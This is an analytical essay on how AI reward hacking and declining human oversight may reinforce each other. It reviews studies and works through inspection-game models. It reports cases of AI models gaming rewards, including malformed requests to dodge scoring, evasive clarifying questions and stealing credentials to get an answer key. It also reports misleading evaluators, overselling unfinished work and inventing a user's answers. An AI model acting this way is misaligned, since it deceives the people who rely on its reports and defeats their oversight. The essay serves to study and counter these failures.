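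Some developers also retrain a model on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor does this with Composer, the model in its coding tool. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights and can release a new version as often as every five hours. It measures success partly by whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. A user who stops reading the edits will leave more bad ones in place and complain about fewer of them.

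Composer learned at least two exploits this way. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it earned no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures and the second by changing the reward. Both exploits avoided a probable failure, the situation in which the incentive to exploit is greatest under the break-even formula.

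Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are less likely to succeed in this kind of training, because real users want working code and are less forgiving than a benchmark. That is reasonable for failures that users notice, but Cursor caught the clarifying questions through its own monitoring, which showed a steep fall in the share of responses containing edits. That monitoring would not have caught an exploit that kept edits at the usual level and left users content.

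A developer can also change the system people use without training anything, by choosing between versions. Cursor runs each new version through a set of tests before release and compares versions on live users. A team that tries two agents for a month and keeps the one that caused fewer complaints selects for good work, but also for bad work that nobody noticed. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a less obvious version of the problem. Companies prefer training methods whose models behave well in use, and this favours models that still game their training as long as the gaming doesn't show afterwards.

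An agent's behaviour can also change through its memory or context, meaning notes from earlier sessions and the files it reads before starting work. The essay describes several agents working in parallel to improve a score, one of which cheated blatantly. Another agent merged and summarised their approaches without clearly flagging the cheating, though it acknowledged this at once when asked. The user wasted time tuning the combined result. An exploit the user had missed became the starting point for more work, even though no weights had changed.

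Without any of these channels, the agent does not drift. A deployed model with fixed weights and no memory between sessions will behave in December as it did in June if it gets the same tasks. Its exploit rate may still rise because people give it harder work, and they may well check less by December, but only the people would have changed.

### Training models that people can't mark

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence that imperfect checks change a model in this way. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people approve of, usually with an automated substitute for people's judgments. Wen and colleagues compared how human evaluators judged two small language models before and after this training.

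One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

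The programming model was trained with a reward that simulated a hurried reviewer's checks. A pilot study had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The question-answering model was trained twice, once with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general reward based on ratings from a public chatbot site.

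After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for the answers and by 14.3 points for the programs, but the work was barely more accurate.

| Model and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
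| Answers, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when choosing between two answers. The evaluators remained diligent after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Checking every output had become less effective because the outputs had changed. Wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed them all.

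If overseers check everything, the break-even formula implies that a wrong program that looks right earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever the attempt's chance of success is below the rate at which overseers approve wrong programs. That rate was about 30% before training and 48% after it. The comparison is rough, since many wrong programs are honest mistakes and not exploits. Still, it suggests that training on a weak check can make the next check less likely to detect exploits, even when the overseer tries just as hard.

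Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the work was actually correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is strong evidence that the gaps in the reward caused the problem, and that reward training does not always produce it. The models were tiny by current standards and the evaluators had little time, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to a professional reviewing a modern agent's work.

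### Accuracy collapsing as reward rises

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, followed a small model throughout training and could see when the reward stopped reflecting whether its answers were correct. They trained it on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and gave a higher reward the more probability it assigned to "Yes".

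At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a comparison run that used the true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem. The solutions had become formulaic, with the final answer repeated many times or claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

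When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the judgements of four different models, accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model being trained found patterns that most of the evaluators would accept. A few reliable checks helped much more than extra evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw the true answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw 1%.

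The 1% result is better than the simple break-even formula predicts. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a minimum checking rate of 10%, even with perfect checks. The difference may arise because the reward was the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. A caught exploit could therefore lose far more reward than an undetected one gained. Suppose an exploit raises the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99.9%, which adds about 0.05 to the reward, while being caught drops the probability to 1%, which lowers the reward by about 4.6. A checking rate of 1% would then nearly cancel the gain.

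This result doesn't justify an engineer reviewing only 1% of an agent's changes. The checks that rescued the training used known answers to school mathematics problems, so their detection probability was close to 1. Few software reviewers have checks that reliable. The experiment also held the amount of checking fixed in each run and included no human reviewer whose habits could have changed in response.

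### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn a particular exploit, such as repeating its answer, or a general habit of finding out what the grader rewards and doing that. The general habit is more worrying because it would carry over to gaps in checking that the model never encountered in training. It is also hard to measure, because a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

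Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader or the user by giving them false beliefs about what each prefers. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents saying that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. To the extent that both copies wrote in the style their documents said the grader preferred, the model was seeking reward. The styles differed only in trivial ways, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had no other good reason to prefer one.

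The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing documents. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and Højmark and colleagues do not know why.

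The next test had higher stakes than the one involving quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completed tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not create its willingness to break promises. The results showed that the late version would mostly keep its word if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

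A model like that may behave well only if it believes that someone rewards good behaviour. Lighter checking could then change its behaviour even without further training, if the model worked out from its surroundings that nobody was checking. This remains conjecture, because Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader would reward, not how often it checked. They also tested versions of o3 other than the one OpenAI released.

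In a much larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Anthropic model the size of its Opus models on 80 sets of real training tasks that they knew could be exploited. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a normal training run without Anthropic's efforts to prevent and detect cheating. The model learned to exploit the tasks and went much further in later simulations, where it stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks. The trained model appeared well behaved when there was no sign of a grader or when misbehaving would not raise the score.

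The before-and-after comparison alone can't separate the effect of exploitable tasks from the effect of much more training. Because the researchers chose tasks they knew were exploitable, the result is closer to a worst case than to what happens when a team gradually checks less. Still, it strongly suggests that exploits a model learns in training spread beyond the tasks where it learned them.

### Agents that seek to appear successful

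In ordinary use, the most common result is that agents make their work look more successful than it is. Redwood Research's essay, which draws mainly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes agents that oversell their results, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, which Redwood calls "apparent-success-seeking". In one case, the researcher asked an agent to convert a program so that its tasks could be interrupted. The agent added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. Existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The agent said it had kept the old code for "backward compatibility", and it didn't admit that the conversion hadn't been made until it was asked directly.

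The essay mostly blames how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If graders miss a skipped step but penalise a visible failure, an agent scores better by skipping the difficult part and not mentioning it. The researcher doubts that the agents have a coherent plan to deceive, and thinks they act on a jumble of habits that scored well in training. This explanation fits the break-even account, but the researcher inferred it from the agents' behaviour without access to the training data, and acknowledges that some of the failures may be a lack of ability. The work was also unusually difficult and the agents ran for long periods without supervision, so other users will probably see less of this behaviour.

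Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for the same behaviour across a much wider range of users, and found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection of coding work. A session could count without evidence that the agent meant to mislead. In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The user noticed only because they couldn't remember answering any questions.

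A rate of 1.8% shows that overselling happens, but not whether it is increasing. Transluce warns that comparisons between models are unreliable because each model in the collection had worked on different sessions. Sessions like these also cannot show whether weak checks in training caused the overselling.

### Why newer versions are not always worse

Exploitation has not risen steadily with each new version of AI systems, as it should if weak checking were the only influence on them. This is largely because developers also look for exploits and train against them. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that have no honest solution, and on 20.0% when the instructions told it not to. Both rates were lower than for all earlier models. Redwood Research considers the 20% similar to earlier models'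 rates and finds this worrying because Anthropic was presumably trying to reduce the rate.

A later comparison shows a larger drop. After several Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by attacking targets outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Part of that drop reflects how unusually bad Mythos 5 was. But Anthropic also found that biased reasoning, its term for reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, had generally declined across its released models. The rate of biased reasoning did not rise over the training runs it examined, and adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour lowered it.

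Progress can also reverse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in a test where models run a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than the deceptive models before it, but Claude Fable 5 then behaved more like those earlier models. Rogero compares several benchmarks and finds that more capable models cheat more on some and less on others, with exceptions for particular companies' models.

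Developers sometimes tighten the checks during training as well. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes a statement from Anthropic saying that the company paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks in 2026 and added an automatic monitor to them. Most of the training then resumed, but some tasks stayed on hold until someone could review them by hand.

These efforts work best on exploits that developers can see and count. Redwood Research gives a 70% chance that the behaviour it describes will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. It expects similar behaviour to persist on work that is very hard to check, where experts often disagree and no program can test the answer. On such work *d* is low for both the developer and the engineer, so both may fail to notice that exploits are being rewarded.

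## How can each side's change push the other further?

Mutual reinforcement requires AI systems and their overseers to influence each other. They could do so through at least five links, which differ a lot in speed and in how much evidence supports them.

| Link | What passes | How fast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals become reward | Ratings and acceptances, from overseers to the AI system | Hours to months | Companies train on approvals; the effect of tired reviewers is conjecture |
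| The record hides failures | A falling count of discoveries, which reassures overseers | By the next report | Follows from arithmetic; how teams respond is conjecture |
| Output outgrows review | More work for each overseer | Weeks to months | Mostly argument |
| Skills fade | Less first-hand practice for overseers | Months to years | Measurements from other tasks; conjecture for agents |
| People like output that weakens their judgement | Agreement and ready-made answers, then good ratings in return | Minutes, within a conversation | Researchers have measured the ratings; one test found little effect on the reward |

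Only approvals and ratings can change the AI system itself. The other influences act on people, and a misleading record or a growing workload could weaken their checking even if the agent never changed. A company whose approvals are never used to train models or choose between them could therefore lose most of its oversight without any feedback loop between the two sides.

### Approvals that become reward

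Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which an overseer who is tired, or who has lost track of the agent after watching it for a long time, approves whatever reads well. Training then favours output that makes the next review even shallower. An alert overseer would go through the agent's plan and might withhold approval.

Nobody has to intend this. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it can happen whenever a developer measures approval but wants correct actions that someone has properly examined. They write that "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel."

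Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can present the same plan in full or as a smooth summary. Overseers approve the full plan 80% of the time, whether or not they are tired. Alert overseers approve the summary only 60% of the time, because they often ask what it leaves out, while tired ones approve it 90% of the time. If tired people do a share *s* of the reviews, the summary's approval rate is 60% + 30% × *s*, so training favours the summary over the full plan only when *s* is above two thirds. If summaries also make people less attentive, *s* then rises further.

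Mitchell and colleagues call the loop only "potential", and some of its steps have much better support than others. People do mistake fluency for accuracy. The paper cites studies in which users treated ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was right. In another study, experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do.

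Companies also train on approvals, as Cursor does with users' reactions to its coding model. In a live comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The comparison tested both versions over the same period, so a general decline in users' attention shouldn't explain these results. But they could come from either better code or code that only looks better.

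Those reactions now arrive within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that people using longer-running agents will return only every few hours to judge a finished result, making their feedback rarer but clearer. The feedback may well be clearer about whether the result works, but it will probably be less informative about how the agent got there.

The weakest step is from training on approval to output that people can't judge. Wen and colleagues tested this step directly and found that evaluators approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because they made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the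 original claims. The percentages Wen and colleagues reported are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned manipulative strategies for getting good ratings, and that standard tests could miss these strategies. Such simulations can show that the incentive leads to manipulation, but they provide little evidence of how often real users would reward it.

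OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case in which an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial liked it. A trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model partly trained to win approval. The case shows only half of the loop, because nothing suggests that the users had become less careful over time.

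This link could weaken as developers train more on feedback from other models, a trend that Mitchell and colleagues note and take as a further reason not to count on human ratings to correct a system. A tired engineer's approvals may then never affect the reward, although the model that replaces the engineer has gaps of its own.

### A record that improves because nobody looks

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs a month, 50 of them (5%) contain an exploit, and checking one of those 50 reveals the exploit half the time (*d* = 0.5). If overseers check 50% of all outputs, they will look at about 25 of the exploits and can expect to find 12.5. If they cut checking to 10%, they will look at about five and can expect to find 2.5.

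The exploit rate has not changed, but an overseer who counts incidents sees an 80% improvement. Meanwhile, undetected exploits have risen from 37.5 to 47.5. The count could stay low even if the agent became much worse:

| Checking rate | Exploit rate | Expected discoveries | Undetected exploits | Discoveries per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
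| 10% | 10% | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| 10% | 25% | 12.5 | 237.5 | 12.5 |

After the cut, the exploit rate would have to rise fivefold before overseers discovered as many exploits as they used to.

An overseer who divides discoveries by the number of checks avoids this mistake, provided the checks are a random sample. The result is 2.5 per 100 checks both before and after the cut. But fewer checks make the estimate less certain. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, grows from about 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. The chance that a month's checks find nothing rises from about three in a million to 8%.

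Dividing the number of discovered exploits by the number of checks corrects for a change in *m* but not for a change in the detection probability, *d*. If the exploit rate doubled from 5% to 10% while *d* halved from 0.5 to 0.25, overseers would still discover 2.5 exploits per 100 checks.

When a team checks less of an AI system's work, it finds fewer of the incidents that occur. We can only guess how managers will respond to the lower count. A team that sets next month's checking by last month's incidents would cut checking again, while one that keeps a fixed random sample would not. In the first case, checking could fall each time the team reads its own reports.

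### More output, higher quotas, less time

Growth in reviewers' workload may also lead to further growth. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that when AI speeds up production, organisations give reviewers higher quotas and tighter time limits. Reviewers then stop asking whether an output is right and instead look for surface features that right outputs usually have. Managers see work flowing smoothly and raise quotas again, which leaves reviewers even less time. Sarma calls this the "Convergence Crisis" because reviewers come to optimise for a cleared queue much as the AI system optimises for its reward.

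Quotas are especially misleading when the record still shows every check. Suppose an engineer has ten hours a week for review and looks at every change, 5% of which contain an exploit. The engineer catches half of the exploits when each change gets fifteen minutes, and that share falls in proportion to the time spent on each change.

| Changes a week | Minutes for each | Exploits | Caught | Missed | Caught per 100 checks |
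|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 160 | 3.75 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.6 |

The checking rate stays at 100%, and the engineer still catches one exploit every week. The agent hasn't changed, but missed exploits have risen from one a week to seven. A manager who divided discoveries by checks would wrongly conclude that the agent had become four times better. Real detection won't be exactly proportional to review time, because some exploits are obvious at a glance and others would be missed even in an hour's reading.

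The time needed for a proper check may also be growing. Mitchell and colleagues point out that supervising an agent can mean following its reasoning, choice of tools, changes of plan and exchanges with other software, some of which disappear before anyone can read them.

Sarma offers no measurements of quotas or review times. The workload link depends on whether managers respond to quick reviews by asking for more of them, which a researcher could check in a company's records. It doesn't require the philosophical paper's main thesis, that systems built by optimisation can't be governed by norms at all. Sarma accepts that management by metrics was restricting professional judgement long before AI, and that organisations can reverse the damage.

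Competition might stop companies from keeping strict human oversight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies which keep it would probably fall behind those that hand more control to AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a similar point about computer security, where a system can patch a flaw in seconds. Waiting for a person's approval slows this down, and Ghanem expects companies to remove that step. Both arguments are about incentives, and their strength depends on the cost of failure. A company whose unchecked agent deletes a customer's database may lose more than it saved on reviewers.

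Giving each reviewer more work does not make any single change more likely to contain an exploit. Growing workloads and reduced checking can reinforce each other without changing the agent's behaviour, unless the hurried approvals are also used to train it.

### Reviewers who no longer do the work

An engineer with plenty of time may still catch fewer mistakes after a year of reviewing code instead of writing it. In that case *m* stays the same and *d* falls. Bainbridge worried about this in automated plants, and Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

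Studies link long use of AI and other automation to weaker critical thinking and worse recognition of abnormalities. Developers who hand work to agents can become so distant from the code that they struggle to find and fix even simple problems. Experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to work in an unfamiliar language. Beginners may never acquire the skills.

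This evidence is suggestive but mostly indirect. One of the studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this is only weak evidence that an engineer will miss a fake compiler. A direct test would measure how well the same reviewers find comparable faults before and after months of work with an agent, and compare them with a group who kept writing their own code.

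Overseers could also become more skilled, since someone who has read a thousand changes from one agent may learn where it cuts corners. Mitchell and colleagues consider the related objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is still running. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This second reply works well for new kinds of failure, but less well for bad habits that persist from one version to the next.

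An average detection rate can also hide where a reviewer is weak. Ghanem uses a formula from older research on software reliability. Let *b* be the chance that the builder, here the agent, produces a flaw on a given task, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it. Both vary from task to task. The share of tasks with a flaw that gets through is then

average *b* × average *t* + the covariance of *b* and *t*.

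The covariance is positive when the agent and the reviewer tend to struggle with the same tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are familiar and half are unusual. The agent produces flaws in 1% of the familiar tasks, and the reviewer misses 20% of them. It produces flaws in 9% of the unusual tasks, and the reviewer misses 80% of those. Multiplying the average flaw rate (5%) by the average miss rate (50%) gives an undetected flaw in 2.5% of tasks. The real figure is 3.7%, because most of the flaws are in the tasks where the reviewer is weakest. The reviewer misses 74% of the agent's flaws, but would miss only 50% if they were spread evenly across the tasks.

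If people hand over the unusual work first, or never learn it, their skill will fade where they need it most. Ghanem also expects reviewers' judgement to become less independent of the system's as they are exposed to it, particularly when they see its verdict before forming a view. In an experiment Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure. This shows dependence on the assistant at the time, but not that skills fade over months.

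A team could hand the review to another model to save time, but the second model may overlook the same flaws as the first. Ghanem cites research which found that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Even models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public code.

### Output that people like although it weakens their judgement

The largest study of whether people approve of AI output that could weaken their judgement is more about personal advice than code. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. A Claude model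 rated the severity, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential for severely distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table combines the paper's results with the rates in Anthropic's summary of it. "Average" means the share of thumbs-up ratings across all rated conversations.

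| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where it seemed to have come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

People who sent a message Claude had drafted sometimes came back to say they regretted it, which helps explain the low ratings for actions. People who adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, so they had no reason to complain. Training on these ratings would provide some correction for bad actions but would reward false beliefs.

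Sharma and colleagues also found something like a loop within single conversations. Where beliefs were at risk, a user usually asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did so, and the user built a larger claim on top. Most of the groups of conversations they examined escalated in this way. This doesn't require training, because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one. The person and the model did push each other further in these conversations, but the study was only observational, so it doesn't show what would have happened if Claude had disagreed. Conversations about value judgements and actions were mostly stable, though a fair number of those about actions also escalated.

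It is less clear whether the users' preference reaches the model's training. Developers often train a preference model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and selected replies using a standard preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies as users do, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set should have produced them more often. The rate barely changed, so the preference model neither amplified the problem nor corrected it.

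The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, as it would if there were a feedback loop through training. But the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or they may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models might also draw fewer complaints about simple errors, making these conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues rightly do not pick one cause.

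These findings apply only loosely to engineers who oversee coding agents. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Part of that gap exists because an early filter removed purely technical conversations as irrelevant, so the study can't be used to determine whether programmers also prefer output that discourages scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like a system less when it is designed to prevent overreliance. If that holds for code review, a developer who follows users' ratings could end up removing the features that keep reviewers alert.

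### Exploits that cause visible failures

A strong objection to all of this is that exploits are bad work, and bad work usually causes problems. Customers complain, the engineer starts reading closely again, and the developer fixes the reward. More exploits would then lead to more checking instead of a loop towards failure. Jackson and colleagues make this argument about training on real users, where they say each attempted exploit is in effect a bug report.

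OpenAI's flattering model is a good example of such a correction. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Because of the fault, it also decided within days to test for flattery before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

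The objection holds when an exploit soon causes a failure that someone can trace to the agent's work. The fake compiler that Zhao and colleagues found is an example, since it would fail on the first program missing from its table. The objection also holds when a developer can see a pattern that no single user would report, as Cursor did when its model began asking questions to put off risky edits.

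It is much weaker for exploits that cause trouble late. A security hole may go unnoticed for a month, long after the approval was counted as a success. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, the complaint could arrive 144 versions later. The developer can still correct the current model, but only if someone connects the failure to a change that a user accepted weeks earlier.

Some exploits may never be corrected, either because the harm falls on someone who doesn't know that an AI system was involved or because the output is a judgement that no later event clearly contradicts. In Sharma and colleagues' study, for example, ratings fell when people regretted what they had done but stayed high when people had come to believe something false. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those areas.

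Correcting the visible exploits also makes the remaining ones harder to catch on average. Suppose 4% of an agent's outputs contain an obvious exploit, which soon causes a visible failure, and 1% contain a hidden one, which doesn't. Checks catch 60% of the obvious exploits and 10% of the hidden ones, so *d*, the share of all exploits caught, is 50%. Complaints then lead the developer to cut the obvious exploits to 0.5% of outputs. The total exploit rate falls from 5% to 1.5%, and the overseers may reasonably decide to check less. But two thirds of the remaining exploits are hidden, so *d* has dropped to about 27% even though no one has become less skilled or careful. Overseers who still assumed they caught half would estimate the exploit rate at 0.8%, about half the true rate.

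## Do formal models predict a slide, a cycle or a stable balance?

Formal models can produce a slide, a cycle or a stable balance, depending mostly on what the overseer can see. None of these models describes a real team that anyone has measured. They are useful because their assumptions are explicit, so one can change a single assumption and see how the exploit rate and the checking rate change.

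### The inspection game

Game theorists studied inspection long before coding agents existed. In an inspection game, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following rules they would gain by breaking.

Suppose an agent's honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, checking an exploit catches it half the time, and an exploit that gets through does harm equal to the cost of fifty checks. The table shows the average reward each kind of attempt earns in training, and what the engineer gains from a check as a multiple of the check's cost. These numbers are invented, and the rest of the example uses them too.

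| | Engineer checks | Engineer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Agent earns 0.5, engineer gains 24 | Agent earns 1, engineer gains 0 |
| Honest attempt | Agent earns 0.9, engineer loses 1 | Agent earns 0.9, engineer gains 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the engineer never checks, exploits earn more than honest work, and training makes them more common. Once they are common, checking is worthwhile. If the engineer then checks everything, exploits earn only 0.5 and die out. The checks then find nothing, so the engineer stops checking, and exploits again earn more than honest work.

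The game has one balance, called a mixed equilibrium because each side mixes its two options. If the engineer checks a random 20% of changes, an exploit earns 0.9 on average, the same as honest work. If 4% of changes contain an exploit, a check prevents one unit of harm on average, which equals the one unit the engineer loses by checking. At those rates, neither side gains by changing its own rate.

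In this balance, each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so a harsher penalty for exploits doesn't reduce them. Suppose a caught exploit earns −1 instead of 0. Checking 10% of changes is then enough to make exploits no better than honest work, so the engineer halves the checking and the exploit rate stays at 4%. The share of changes with an undetected exploit rises slightly, from 3.6% to 3.8%. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the same result for crime, where the equilibrium crime rate doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. Making checks easier or more effective does lower the exploit rate. If every check caught its exploit and a caught exploit still earned 0, the balance would move to 2% exploits and 10% checking.

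The engineer can do better still by checking at a fixed rate, whatever the agent does. *Recursive Inspection Games* builds on an older game by Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods and the other side, who can count the visits, breaks the rules at most once. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule in advance, the other side follows the rules as long as any visits remain. For the engineer, committing to check a random 25% of changes would lower the average reward of an exploit to 0.875, below that of honest work. Training would then drive exploits towards zero, which is a stable balance, but the engineer would have to keep making weekly checks that find almost nothing.

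### An overseer who knows the exploit rate

An equilibrium shows where both sides could rest, but not whether they would ever get there. Suppose instead that each side adjusts gradually:

rate of change of *x* = *a* × *x*(1 − *x*) × [(1 − *q*) − *m* × *d*]

rate of change of *m* = *b* × *m*(1 − *m*) × [*x* × *d* × *H* − *k*]

The first bracket, taken from the break-even formula, is how much more an exploit earns than honest work. The second is the harm an average check prevents minus its cost, where *H* is the harm an exploit does and *k* is the cost of a check. The factors *x*(1 − *x*) and *m*(1 − *m*) keep both rates between 0 and 100% and slow the changes near either end. The speed *a* is how fast training changes the agent, and *b* is how fast the overseer changes habits. Ishikawa and Fontanari derive equations of the same form for citizens and inspectors who copy whichever of their peers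 are doing better.

With *q* = 0.9, *d* = 0.5, *H* = 50 and *k* = 1, the balance is again at 4% exploits and 20% checking. If the engineer is checking 40% of changes when exploits stand at 4%, exploits earn less than honest work and become rarer. Checking that much is then no longer worthwhile, so the engineer cuts back. Once checking falls below 20%, exploits start to grow again, and when they pass 4% the engineer checks more, so the two rates keep cycling.

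The cycles neither grow nor shrink. Close to the balance, a small change in *x* alters only the growth of *m*, and a small change in *m* alters only the growth of *x*. In the usual stability test, this gives two purely imaginary eigenvalues, the mark of a cycle with no damping. Away from the balance, the equations keep one quantity constant throughout:

*b*[ln *x* + 24 ln(1 − *x*)] + *a*[0.1 ln *m* + 0.4 ln(1 − *m*)]

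Each path therefore has to close on itself. The ratio *a*/*b* doesn't move the balance, but it does change the shape of the cycle. These are the ranges when the engineer starts at 40% checking and 4% exploits:

| Speed of training relative to the overseer (*a*/*b*) | Range of exploit rate | Range of checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6% to 4.4% | 7% to 40% |
| 1 | 2.9% to 5.3% | 7% to 40% |
| 10 | 1.3% to 8.9% | 7% to 40% |

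Exploits swing much more widely when an overseer's habits lag behind a fast training process, but the averages over a full cycle are always 4% and 20%.

For part of every cycle, exploits rise while checking falls. A company that kept records only during that period would see what joint drift predicts, even though both rates were about to reverse. Several months in which both get worse are therefore weak evidence of a slide.

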